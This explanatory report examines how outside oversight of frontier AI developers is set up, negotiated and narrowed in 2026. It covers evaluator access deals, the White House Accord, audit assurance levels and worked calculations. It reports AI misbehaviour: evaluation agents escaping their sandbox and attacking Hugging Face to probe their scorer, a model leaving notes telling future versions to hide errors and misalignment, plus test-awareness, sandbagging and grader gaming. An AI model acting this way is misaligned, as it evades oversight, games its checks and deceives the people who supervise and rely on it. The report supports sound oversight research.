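# How outside oversight of frontier AI developers is narrowed or reduced

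## Who oversees frontier AI developers from outside

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. Outside oversight means that organisations the company does not run examine its models and how it builds and guards them. These organisations include research nonprofits, commercial firms and government institutes, and auditors acting under state law are due to join them. Most have no legal right to see anything, so they work with what a developer agrees to show them, and the developer can later decide to show less.

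Few people outside the field took an interest in these arrangements before 2026. In July of that year, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into another company's systems. In September, the leading American developers promised, in rather different words, to let outsiders check their work.

### The organisations and their legal footing

An evaluator, which OpenAI calls an "assessor", is an outside organisation that tests models or reviews a developer's evidence about risk. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Beth Barnes, who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022. According to Business Standard, it began as the evaluation team of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and announced in September 2023 that it would become independent. METR tests AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a programming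 environment to carry out a task in many steps. It measures how long and complex a task an agent can finish without help, and it looks for behaviour that could undermine tests or safety measures.

Other nonprofits are more specialised. Redwood Research focuses on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, and SecureBio evaluates what models can do in biology, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly acts against its developer's intentions. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that he estimates the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

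Some evaluators are businesses. Faculty is the specialist AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture (CNBC, 2026). Irregular, a security company, has published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations rather than its answers. Both nonprofit and business evaluators usually work under a contract with the developer. Outside assessors who work with OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements before they receive confidential material, as OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

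The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government institutes that do similar work. CAISI's predecessor was the US AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and standards. In 2024 OpenAI gave that institute early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the arrangement as a collaboration to improve evaluation methods. So a public institute, too, may be examining an unreleased model because the company offered access.

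Few outside auditors yet have a role set by law. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, as NPR noted. In Illinois, SB 315 will require audits from 2028. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

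### What an oversight body examines

Released models are the easiest to examine because anyone can ask them questions. Internal models are harder to examine because the developer uses them only inside the company, perhaps to write code or run experiments. Developers also save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. An evaluator who compares checkpoints can find out roughly when a troubling behaviour first appeared.

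Much of a modern model's skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly, a grader (often another program) scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. If the model can get a high score by tricking the grader, training strengthens that behavior too. An outsider needs the tasks, the grader and a record of the attempts to find out whether this has happened, and cannot reconstruct any of them from a conversation with the finished model.

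The remaining material concerns the company as much as the model. Monitoring records come from systems that track what models do and flag suspicious actions. Incident files show what went wrong, who noticed and how the company responded. Safety policies set out the company's commitments, such as which tests it must run before a release.

These materials are used for testing models and auditing companies. Evaluators test a model by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Their findings apply to that model under those conditions. An outside auditor examines a developer's practices and claims against a stated standard and reports a conclusion. If a test showed a model refusing to help with a dangerous pathogen, an auditor would also check whether the company had that safeguard running for every customer, whether staff read the alerts it produced, and whether the company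 had ever held back a release when its own policy required it.

Some outside assessments fall between testing and auditing. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify, its staff trained the model further towards harmful ability to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods and results. The review took several weeks and changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. This was closer to auditing than to testing because the assessors were checking the company's evidence, although OpenAI had framed the question.

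Evaluators acknowledge that a test can establish little on its own. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to generalise results much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex, especially where several agents interact. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that the field is therefore losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where they believe no one is watching or controlling them. Mallen still thinks testing is useful, and that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of a distant goal. But if a model behaves differently when tested, records of what it did during training and ordinary internal work become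 more valuable, and only the developer holds those records.

### The first arrangements

Early evaluators had little authority. People kept mistaking METR for an auditor of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it worked on, so it issued a statement saying, "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." METR described its work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and denied that it had provided meaningful oversight.

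METR gave three reasons. Non-disclosure agreements covered everything, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its findings would inform a decision to deploy a model. It also lacked the access that a proper evaluation required.

On GPT-4, METR could quote OpenAI's system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a new model. OpenAI had given ARC several early versions of GPT-4, but ARC could not fine-tune them, that is, train them a little further, for instance to bring out abilities that do not show in ordinary behaviour. ARC also never had the version that OpenAI deployed, which could take in longer texts and was better at solving problems. Weaknesses in such areas were part of what had held the earlier versions back in ARC's tests. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that ARC would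 need to test the final model, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities at launch. Someone who heard that an independent group had checked GPT-4 would have had no reason to suspect these limits.

METR did not claim a future role as auditor either. Its priority was the science of evaluation, and it hoped to design procedures that a government, another evaluator or a company's own staff could use. It asked that somebody have "formal arrangements and access commitments".

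By November 2025 access had improved considerably, at least at OpenAI. For GPT-5, the company had given outside organisations early checkpoints, and those working on cybersecurity and biology could test versions with and without safety measures. Several organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI explained that sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test, might be visible only there. By default, OpenAI still offered narrower access, to models it meant to release, and gave deeper access where an evaluation needed it. It did not say that anyone else could decide when deeper access was needed.

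### The promises of 2026

A few outsiders had already done small-scale work inside a developer by then. For one METR report, a red-teamer, who plays the attacker to find weaknesses, spent three weeks inside Anthropic with instructions to imagine being an evil version of Claude, the company's model. The interviewer Rob Wiblin (2026) discussed the report in May 2026. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tougher oversight, as reported in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He argued that models should have to be tested by qualified third parties for four kinds of risk, and that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw a model, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft.

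Between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents escaped their closed environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, datasets and tools. METR, with a small team, and Redwood Research later investigated the agents' conduct. In its report of 26 August, METR put the number of agents at about 1,200. They were supposed to work separately, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

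In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei conceded that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. He still gave it as one of two reasons for slowing the development of AI capabilities, the other being AI's growing part in building its own successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That forecast, by the head of a competing company, goes beyond what the incident establishes. The incident shows that a developer's agents can do damage outside the company during a test, when an outside check timed for a model's release may not yet have begun.

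As a remedy, Amodei proposed that every frontier company grant "ongoing, employee-like access" to "embedded" evaluators from outside organisations such as METR. The evaluators would work inside the company and use its internal systems. They would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and help to assess the alignment of "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes". Alignment means how far a model's behaviour follows human intentions and values. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In a later passage, which The Indian Express quoted in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that such evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. This goes well beyond testing models and includes most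 of what an audit would need, but the proposal named no standard for the evaluators to apply.

Anthropic committed to the step immediately, without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of them. In a post on X the same day, he described the offer as "permanent, employee-level access to our systems". Altman replied within hours that a commitment to "independent evaluators with employee-like access" was "a great idea, and we will do the same", and that there would be more to share soon. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026) reproduces his post. In it, he gave no date, named no evaluator and did not specify what an evaluator would see. He also did not repeat the words "ongoing" or "permanent", although "the same" most naturally covers them. Later that month, Anthropic acknowledged, as CNBC reported, that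 no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings.

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six executives signed a third version of the promise at the White House, a one-page document titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Amodei, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

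The Accord consists of four "layers of controls and audits". A company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that these controls work. The company also engages "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Finally, an independent board committee receives the internal and external reviewers' reports and sees that the company fixes the problems they find.

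The document has no legal force, imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as The National Law Review pointed out in *Trump's AI Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also names no auditors and sets no technical standards for what they must test. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that companies could now "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress in *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Her criticism is fair on enforcement, but the signatures still had some value. Until then, Trump administration officials had distrusted the groups best placed to do such reviews, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump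 backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The signatories also accepted that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that the Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry" to his own, but the similarity is loose. Under the Accord, an external auditor could visit once a year, look at the controls the company chose to present, and report to the board. None of its four layers requires evaluators to work inside the company, gives them an employee's access, or provides for publication.

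Anthropic brought in Faculty, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a pilot that appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had offered, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord but did not mention the pledge of 12 September. The newsletter writer thezvi noted the omission in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and took it as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger of its two promises.

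## What it means to narrow an oversight body

Accounts of OpenAI's November agreements differ on how much access they give. Lama Ahmad, the company's frontier assurances lead, wrote on X that OpenAI was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes to their access". They can both be right, because Ahmad's description fits a comparison with the access outsiders used to get, while Von Arx was comparing the agreements with an ordinary employee's access, which Altman had promised in September.

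Narrowing an oversight body means reducing its mandate, access, publication rights, staff or time relative to a stated baseline. The mandate is what the body has authority to examine, decide and report. Anyone who claims that a developer or government has narrowed an oversight body therefore has to specify what was reduced and the baseline used for comparison.

### Seven dimensions

Narrowing an oversight body can mean limiting its function, its subject matter, its access to records and people, its staff, how long it can work, its right to publish, or the consequences its findings can have.

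A body's function is the kind of work it does. Testing a model, auditing a company against a standard, investigating an incident and advising engineers are different functions, even if the same people do all of them. Checking whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments is an evaluator's primary function, according to thezvi, who complained that none of OpenAI's four assessors would do it. A body's subject matter is the set of models, training runs and risks that it may examine. For example, METR's first assessment under the November agreement covers a single reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest so far.

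An assessor may have access to a company's records but not its employees, or the reverse. Von Arx pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees can tell outsiders what they have missed.

How much an oversight body reads of the material it can access depends on how many staff it has and how long they have. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first, and later visits brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, so more records would not have helped them much without more people or more days. They described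 the agents as having significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

Publication determines whether anyone outside the developer learns of a finding. The consequences of a finding depend on the overseer's powers. A regulator might block a release because of it, while an evaluator under contract can usually only recommend a change. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes the usual arrangement in biological testing, in which companies often define the scope themselves and no rule requires them to act on the auditors' findings.

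Staff and duration measure an oversight body's size, and a body can shrink without losing its function. If a government institute loses half its staff but keeps its power to demand records, question employees and publish, it will do the same job on fewer models. But if a developer asks a forty-person team that used to verify its safety claims to help its engineers fix faults instead, the team loses its function even though it keeps all its staff.

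Small teams can also do real oversight. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misbehaving agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. More funding does not by itself broaden an oversight body's mandate. METR had announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its November work at OpenAI still began with one training run.

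Outsiders can usually see changes in an oversight body's size more easily than changes in its function. Staff numbers and funding often become public, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers typically grant access to non-public information through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### Four baselines

A critic can compare an agreement with a promise, earlier practice, a legal duty or what is needed to answer the question. Each comparison leads to a different assessment of METR's November agreement with OpenAI.

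The agreement narrows the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. METR may sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts in training and evaluation, and monitoring records, all from one run. An employee studying the same problem could presumably look at other runs and ask colleagues about them on Slack.

METR's access to OpenAI's training records in November widened oversight compared with earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it reached the model through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model and receiving its answers. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, along with a set-up guide and answers to a questionnaire, but no comparable access to the training records. In November, METR got samples of those records from one chosen run, and within that run it could set its own priorities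 and decide how to search. The added access is substantial, even though it covered only one run, because the records can show whether training rewarded cheating.

Illinois does not require audits until 2028, so there was no legal duty to breach in 2026. Compared with what the law required, almost any voluntary agreement that year counts as generous. This comparison helps decide whether a company broke the law, but it is little help in judging whether the oversight was good.

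It is harder to establish what the question requires. In October METR had proposed that outsiders who run experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have, including training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which envisaged a broad survey of misalignment, but did not concede that METR needed the broader scope. The agreement is therefore narrow by this baseline too, although METR set the baseline itself and an evaluator has reasons to ask for more.

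This last baseline also changes over time. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that because models increasingly recognise tests, evaluators need deeper access, including "white-box" access, which lets them inspect and alter the model's internal computations. If that is right, an evaluator with the same access it had two years ago is now less able to evaluate models, even though no one has reduced its access.

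Measuring only against promises has a different defect, because it is hardest on the companies that made them. By that measure, a company that promises employee-level access and delivers half of it has narrowed oversight, while one that promised nothing and admits nobody has not. Earlier practice has a similar bias as a baseline, because a developer that never let outsiders in has no practice to retreat from. The fairest baseline for comparing companies is what the overseer needs to answer its question, even if people disagree about what that is.

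### Specialisation and weakening

Oversight is weakened when people become less likely to find a serious problem and make it known. Narrowing an oversight body's mandate often weakens oversight, but not always. For example, an evaluator can drop a test that duplicates another body's work without weakening oversight.

Oversight can also weaken without being narrowed. If a developer doubles the number of agents it runs and the evaluator's team stays the same size, the team will read a smaller share of the records even though its contract has not changed.

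An oversight body specialises when it takes on a smaller subject because its expertise lies there and other bodies cover the rest. The practical test is whether somebody competent, with adequate access, examines what it leaves out. If nobody does, the smaller subject leaves a gap in oversight.

A specialised review can be severe. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of only the section on AI automating research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from such automation by Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model was very low. After reading the argument and non-public material from Anthropic, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. An updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, contains the same verdict. A broad review with a day for each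 section might well have missed the weakness.

But several sound reviews of the parts do not add up to a review of the whole. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake an "abstraction error": an auditor is right about the component examined and wrong about the company's overall risk. They describe four ways it can happen:

- An auditor examines the well-controlled public product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
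- The developer changes a filter, a tool or a setting after the audit, so the deployed system no longer matches the one the auditor tested.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that chains many tool calls.
- The public product is secure, but the storage for the model's weights is not, and a thief can run the stolen weights without any of the product's safeguards.

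A reviewer confined to one section of a risk report could assess that section correctly and still miss all of these. They propose that a lead auditor examine models, computing hardware and governance together, bringing in specialists where needed. Deb Raji, a researcher who has worked as an AI auditor, also called for broad audits at a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation. According to the blog Freedom to Tinker, she wanted audits to cover entire sociotechnical systems, meaning the technology together with the people and institutions around it, while keeping clear targets and objectives. Without clear targets, a team told to examine everything may spend little time on any one part.

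### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how small cuts to oversight combine. Suppose a developer's records contain evidence of a serious problem, and the public learns of it only if the relevant record is open to the outside team, the team has time to read it, someone recognises the problem, and the team is allowed to publish. If these four conditions are independent, the chance that the public learns of the problem is the product of their probabilities. The figures below are invented.

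| Factor | At the start | After a cut of one third |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records open to the team | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Share of open records it has time to read | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Chance of recognising the problem | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Chance of being allowed to publish | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Chance that the public learns of the problem | about 0.32 | about 0.06 |

The chance starts at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.32. Cutting each factor by one third multiplies the chance by (2/3)⁴, or about 0.20, so the public keeps only about a fifth of its original chance. A developer could defend each cut as moderate, and any one of them alone would have left the chance at about 0.22.

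The assumption of independence fails in several ways, first because reading time is limited. At the start, the team reads half of the nine tenths of records that are open, or 45 percent of the total. Suppose this is all it has time to read. If the developer then closes a third of the open records, 60 percent of the total remains open, and the team can still read its 45 percent. It has lost access, but its chance has not changed. Opening the tenth that was closed at the start would likewise have gained it nothing without more staff or time.

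That holds only if the developer closes records without regard to what is in them. If it closes the records that contain the problem, even for innocent reasons, the oversight body has no chance of finding it. This is true however many other records stay open, so the percentage of records left open is a poor measure of access.

The calculation can also be too pessimistic. A problem often leaves traces in several places, such as a monitoring alert, an incident file and a training log. If it appears in three records and the team has an independent 45 percent chance of reading each, the team has about an 83 percent chance of reading at least one. Access to employees also helps, because an employee who knows about the problem can point the team to the right file.

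Permission to publish may depend on what the team found. A developer that approves nine reports in ten might approve every harmless one and block the one with a serious finding. The 0.9 average would then be accurate but useless for predicting whether a serious finding will be published.

A well-chosen narrow scope can raise the other factors enough to make up for what it excludes. A team of specialists that reviews only one area might see 0.9 of the records there, read 0.9 of those, and have a 0.95 chance of recognising a problem and a 0.9 chance of publishing it. If the problem lies in that area, the public learns of it with a chance of about 0.69. If it lies elsewhere, the specialists will not find it. They therefore do better than the generalists, whose figure is 0.32, when the chance that the problem lies in their area is above about 47 percent. If equally good teams cover all the other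 areas, the figure of 0.69 applies to every problem except those that fall in no team's area, which are again the abstraction errors.

### SecureBio and Goodfire

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Reuters reported in October that SecureBio works in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators conduct narrowly scoped investigations and need the company's approval to publish.

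SecureBio's review was narrow in subject matter because the reviewers specialised. SecureBio works on biology and reviewed that chapter, which deserves an expert, while METR reviewed two other sections of the same report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research and development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people making such weapons, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. A biologist can judge whether that is true. But judging whether Anthropic was right to move the threshold partly requires examining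 how the company makes decisions, which a reviewer of one chapter may have no mandate to do.

The arrangement restricts publication more than SecureBio's usual practice does. In its published principles, SecureBio commits to issuing its own report or statement alongside the company's wherever public disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. This rule already excludes results that are unsuitable for disclosure, which is a reasonable precaution because a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could itself help someone cause harm. The approval requirement therefore matters mainly for results SecureBio would consider safe to publish.

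Whether this weakens oversight depends on how Anthropic uses its power to approve publication. If it approves critical reviews as readily as favourable ones, the public loses little. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider wider access and publication rights after the current one. The evidence so far supports describing the arrangement as specialised, with a restriction on publication, but not as weak.

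Goodfire's work at OpenAI instead raises a question about function. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will work inside OpenAI, helping to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Goodfire describes its access to OpenAI's internal models and systems as "deep", which Mother Jones criticised as vague. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for the results is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. The arrangement looked a lot like contract work to thezvi.

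The description is fair, and such contract work may still make models safer. It can also protect against "self-confirmation", the tendency of a company's staff to find what they expect, which was one of the reasons OpenAI gave for outside assessment in 2025. An outsider may notice a fault that the people who built the model no longer see. In the terms of the worked example, Goodfire could have high values for access and recognition. How much the public learns depends on what Goodfire chooses to publish and is allowed to publish.

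Nobody has taken an oversight role away from Goodfire, so its role has not narrowed compared with earlier practice. But OpenAI presents Goodfire as one of four independent assessors whose work supports the company's commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for an outside check on whether a company's controls work. Helping engineers debug a training run is a different function, and a team that had helped correct a run would later be judging partly its own work. A count of OpenAI's outside overseers should probably list Goodfire separately from the other three, unless its published findings turn out to include an assessment of the company's controls.

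### Published scales of assurance

Miles Brundage of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and co-authors from many other organisations have published a scale for the depth of an audit. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, whether favourable or not.

| Level | Typical duration | What the auditor can examine | Feasibility in January 2026 |
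|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, through an API, with some non-public information about it | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | One or more systems with partial access to their internals, internal safety documents, staff in several functions | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to model internals, and any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
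| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

At the two lower levels of the scale, auditors may catch a company's honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception, so their audits cannot rule it out. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol resembles AAL-1, with API access to more than one version of the model and a questionnaire. METR's November assessment is harder to place because it included samples of training records, which belong to AAL-2, but was restricted to a single run, which is closer to AAL-1. Describing an audit on each of the seven dimensions can show such a mixture, which a single level would hide.

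An audit's assurance level does not depend on whether its findings are published or what consequences follow. Brundage and colleagues treat clear reporting as a separate principle, under which the public may receive a summary or a redacted version while the board gets the full report. A developer could move an auditor from AAL-1 to AAL-2, giving it months of interviews and access to internal documents, and in the same contract take away its right to publish without permission. The public would then be less assured of hearing the auditor's conclusion, even though the auditor would have better grounds for it.

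People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the paper, and all three organizations stand to gain work if developers commission deeper audits. Even so, the paper proposes AAL-1, not the highest level, as a starting point for frontier AI generally. It adds that lower levels might suffice where the cost of a deeper audit exceeds the value of the extra confidence. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need research before anyone can carry them out, so it would be unreasonable to call a 2026 agreement narrow merely because it falls short of them.

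## Negotiating what evaluators may examine

Evaluators and developers have no standard contract to start from, so they negotiate the terms of each assessment. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) pointed out in January that the field lacked a common framework for describing types and levels of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Evaluators often get limited model access, information and time, which can make their evaluations less rigorous.

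Sam Altman's pledge on 12 September to give outside auditors employee-like access did not end the bargaining at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers the company dismissed in October, wrote that during his last week he saw auditors negotiating over "small improvements to access and scope". According to his post, which thezvi reproduced, he asked colleagues why this was still being negotiated after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Some negotiation over practical matters such as start dates and security checks was unavoidable, but Balesni was describing a negotiation over what the auditors could see. He had just lost his job and gives only one side, but the terms OpenAI announced in November are consistent with his account.

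### What METR and others asked for

In October 2026, METR made proposals on alignment assessments and the access that outside evaluators need. According to Mother Jones, the alignment proposal was for a broad survey of misalignment to establish the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. METR also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, citing the Hugging Face attack as an example, and wanted the same access as an employee to code and infrastructure for experiments on unreleased models.

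Each request serves a different purpose. A survey is useful when nobody yet knows where the problems are, and incident files show what agents did outside staged tests. The training code and simulation tools would help an evaluator find the cause of a troubling behaviour. It could, for example, repeat a small part of the training with a stricter grader and see whether the behaviour still appears. An evaluator that had only the finished model could describe the behaviour but would have to guess where it came from.

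METR had begun this work before the September pledges. On 28 July, two weeks after the attack, it outlined what questions a thorough outside investigation of such an incident should answer, what access investigators might need, and how they should share their findings.

An evaluator has an interest in asking for more access, so it helps to have a second benchmark. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published one on 21 September. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* examines seven design questions: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. It recommends that developers start hosting embedded assessments immediately and cover at least three areas:

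- the monitoring of agents that the company uses internally
- the security controls and permissions that apply to those agents
- the alignment of the models

GovAI also wants assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for escalating disagreements. It presents these proposals as a starting point. Jacob Charnock, who led the January study of evaluator access, is also the first author of the GovAI proposals.

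At almost the same time, OpenAI published its own list of four areas that it wants outside assessors to examine, along with seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The list gives evaluators some idea of what to expect. It also gives the company an early say over the questions, because an evaluator who proposes work outside the four areas has to argue for an exception.

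### From the question to the end date

Negotiation can narrow an assessment at each stage, beginning with the choice of question. For example, in the 2025 outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, OpenAI told the assessors that a recommendation would be in scope only if it proposed additional evaluations or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. METR (2025) called the scope of its review "intentionally narrow". The review covered two of the three risk categories that OpenAI tracks (biological and chemical weapons, and cybersecurity). It did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or the merits of releasing the weights.

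OpenAI had a practical reason for the 14-day rule, since a company preparing a release has little use for advice it cannot act on in time. But the rule excluded even important recommendations that needed a month of new experiments, and a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. METR did not review the larger decision of whether to release at all, which stayed with OpenAI.

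Apollo Research's agreement of November 2026 sets out four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during use inside the company, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines subversion as a model undermining the alignment or control mechanisms that apply to it or to its successors. OpenAI had recently published a finding of this sort about its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users.

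Framing an assessment as claims makes it precise and lets readers check whether the evaluator answered each one. But it leaves out anything the claims don't cover. An agent that carelessly deletes a customer's files has not subverted anything, so Apollo could find all four claims sound without examining that problem.

Once the parties agree on the question, they choose the models and records. Apollo's access at OpenAI covers only the agreed claims, specific models and specific evaluation periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. Within those limits the access is substantial. Apollo can examine relevant code and datasets, see the results of reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and query checkpoints from the middle of training. The rewards are especially useful because they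 let Apollo see directly which behaviour training strengthened.

OpenAI may withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is useful, but an evaluator will find it hard to enforce. For example, a record of how OpenAI changed a grader halfway through a run could be both a trade secret and embarrassing. If OpenAI withheld the record, Apollo could not judge which reason mattered without having seen it.

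METR's alignment assessment covers only OpenAI's largest training run. Size is a fairly good criterion because it gives the company little freedom to pick a run it knows to be clean, although the largest run need not be the most troublesome. METR will see samples of the run's records, and how much a sample reveals depends on how rare the problem is. In a hypothetical case where a model tampers with its monitoring in one attempt out of 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 attempts has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one case, and a sample of 30,000 has about a 95 percent chance. METR can do better than random sampling if it can search for suspicious attempts, and OpenAI's terms let it decide how to search and adjust its methods as it learns. The size of the sample and the quality of the search tools will matter about as much as the choice of run.

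The next item is a list of employees with whom Apollo may speak. OpenAI selects them, and Apollo may suggest names. NPR reported that if an employee who is not on the list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer who only wants to explain a dataset would probably not mind the company knowing, but one who believes it has ignored a warning has reason to keep quiet, especially after the October dismissals. The list therefore filters out some of the people an evaluator would most want to hear from, even if OpenAI draws it up in good faith and approves every name that Apollo suggests.

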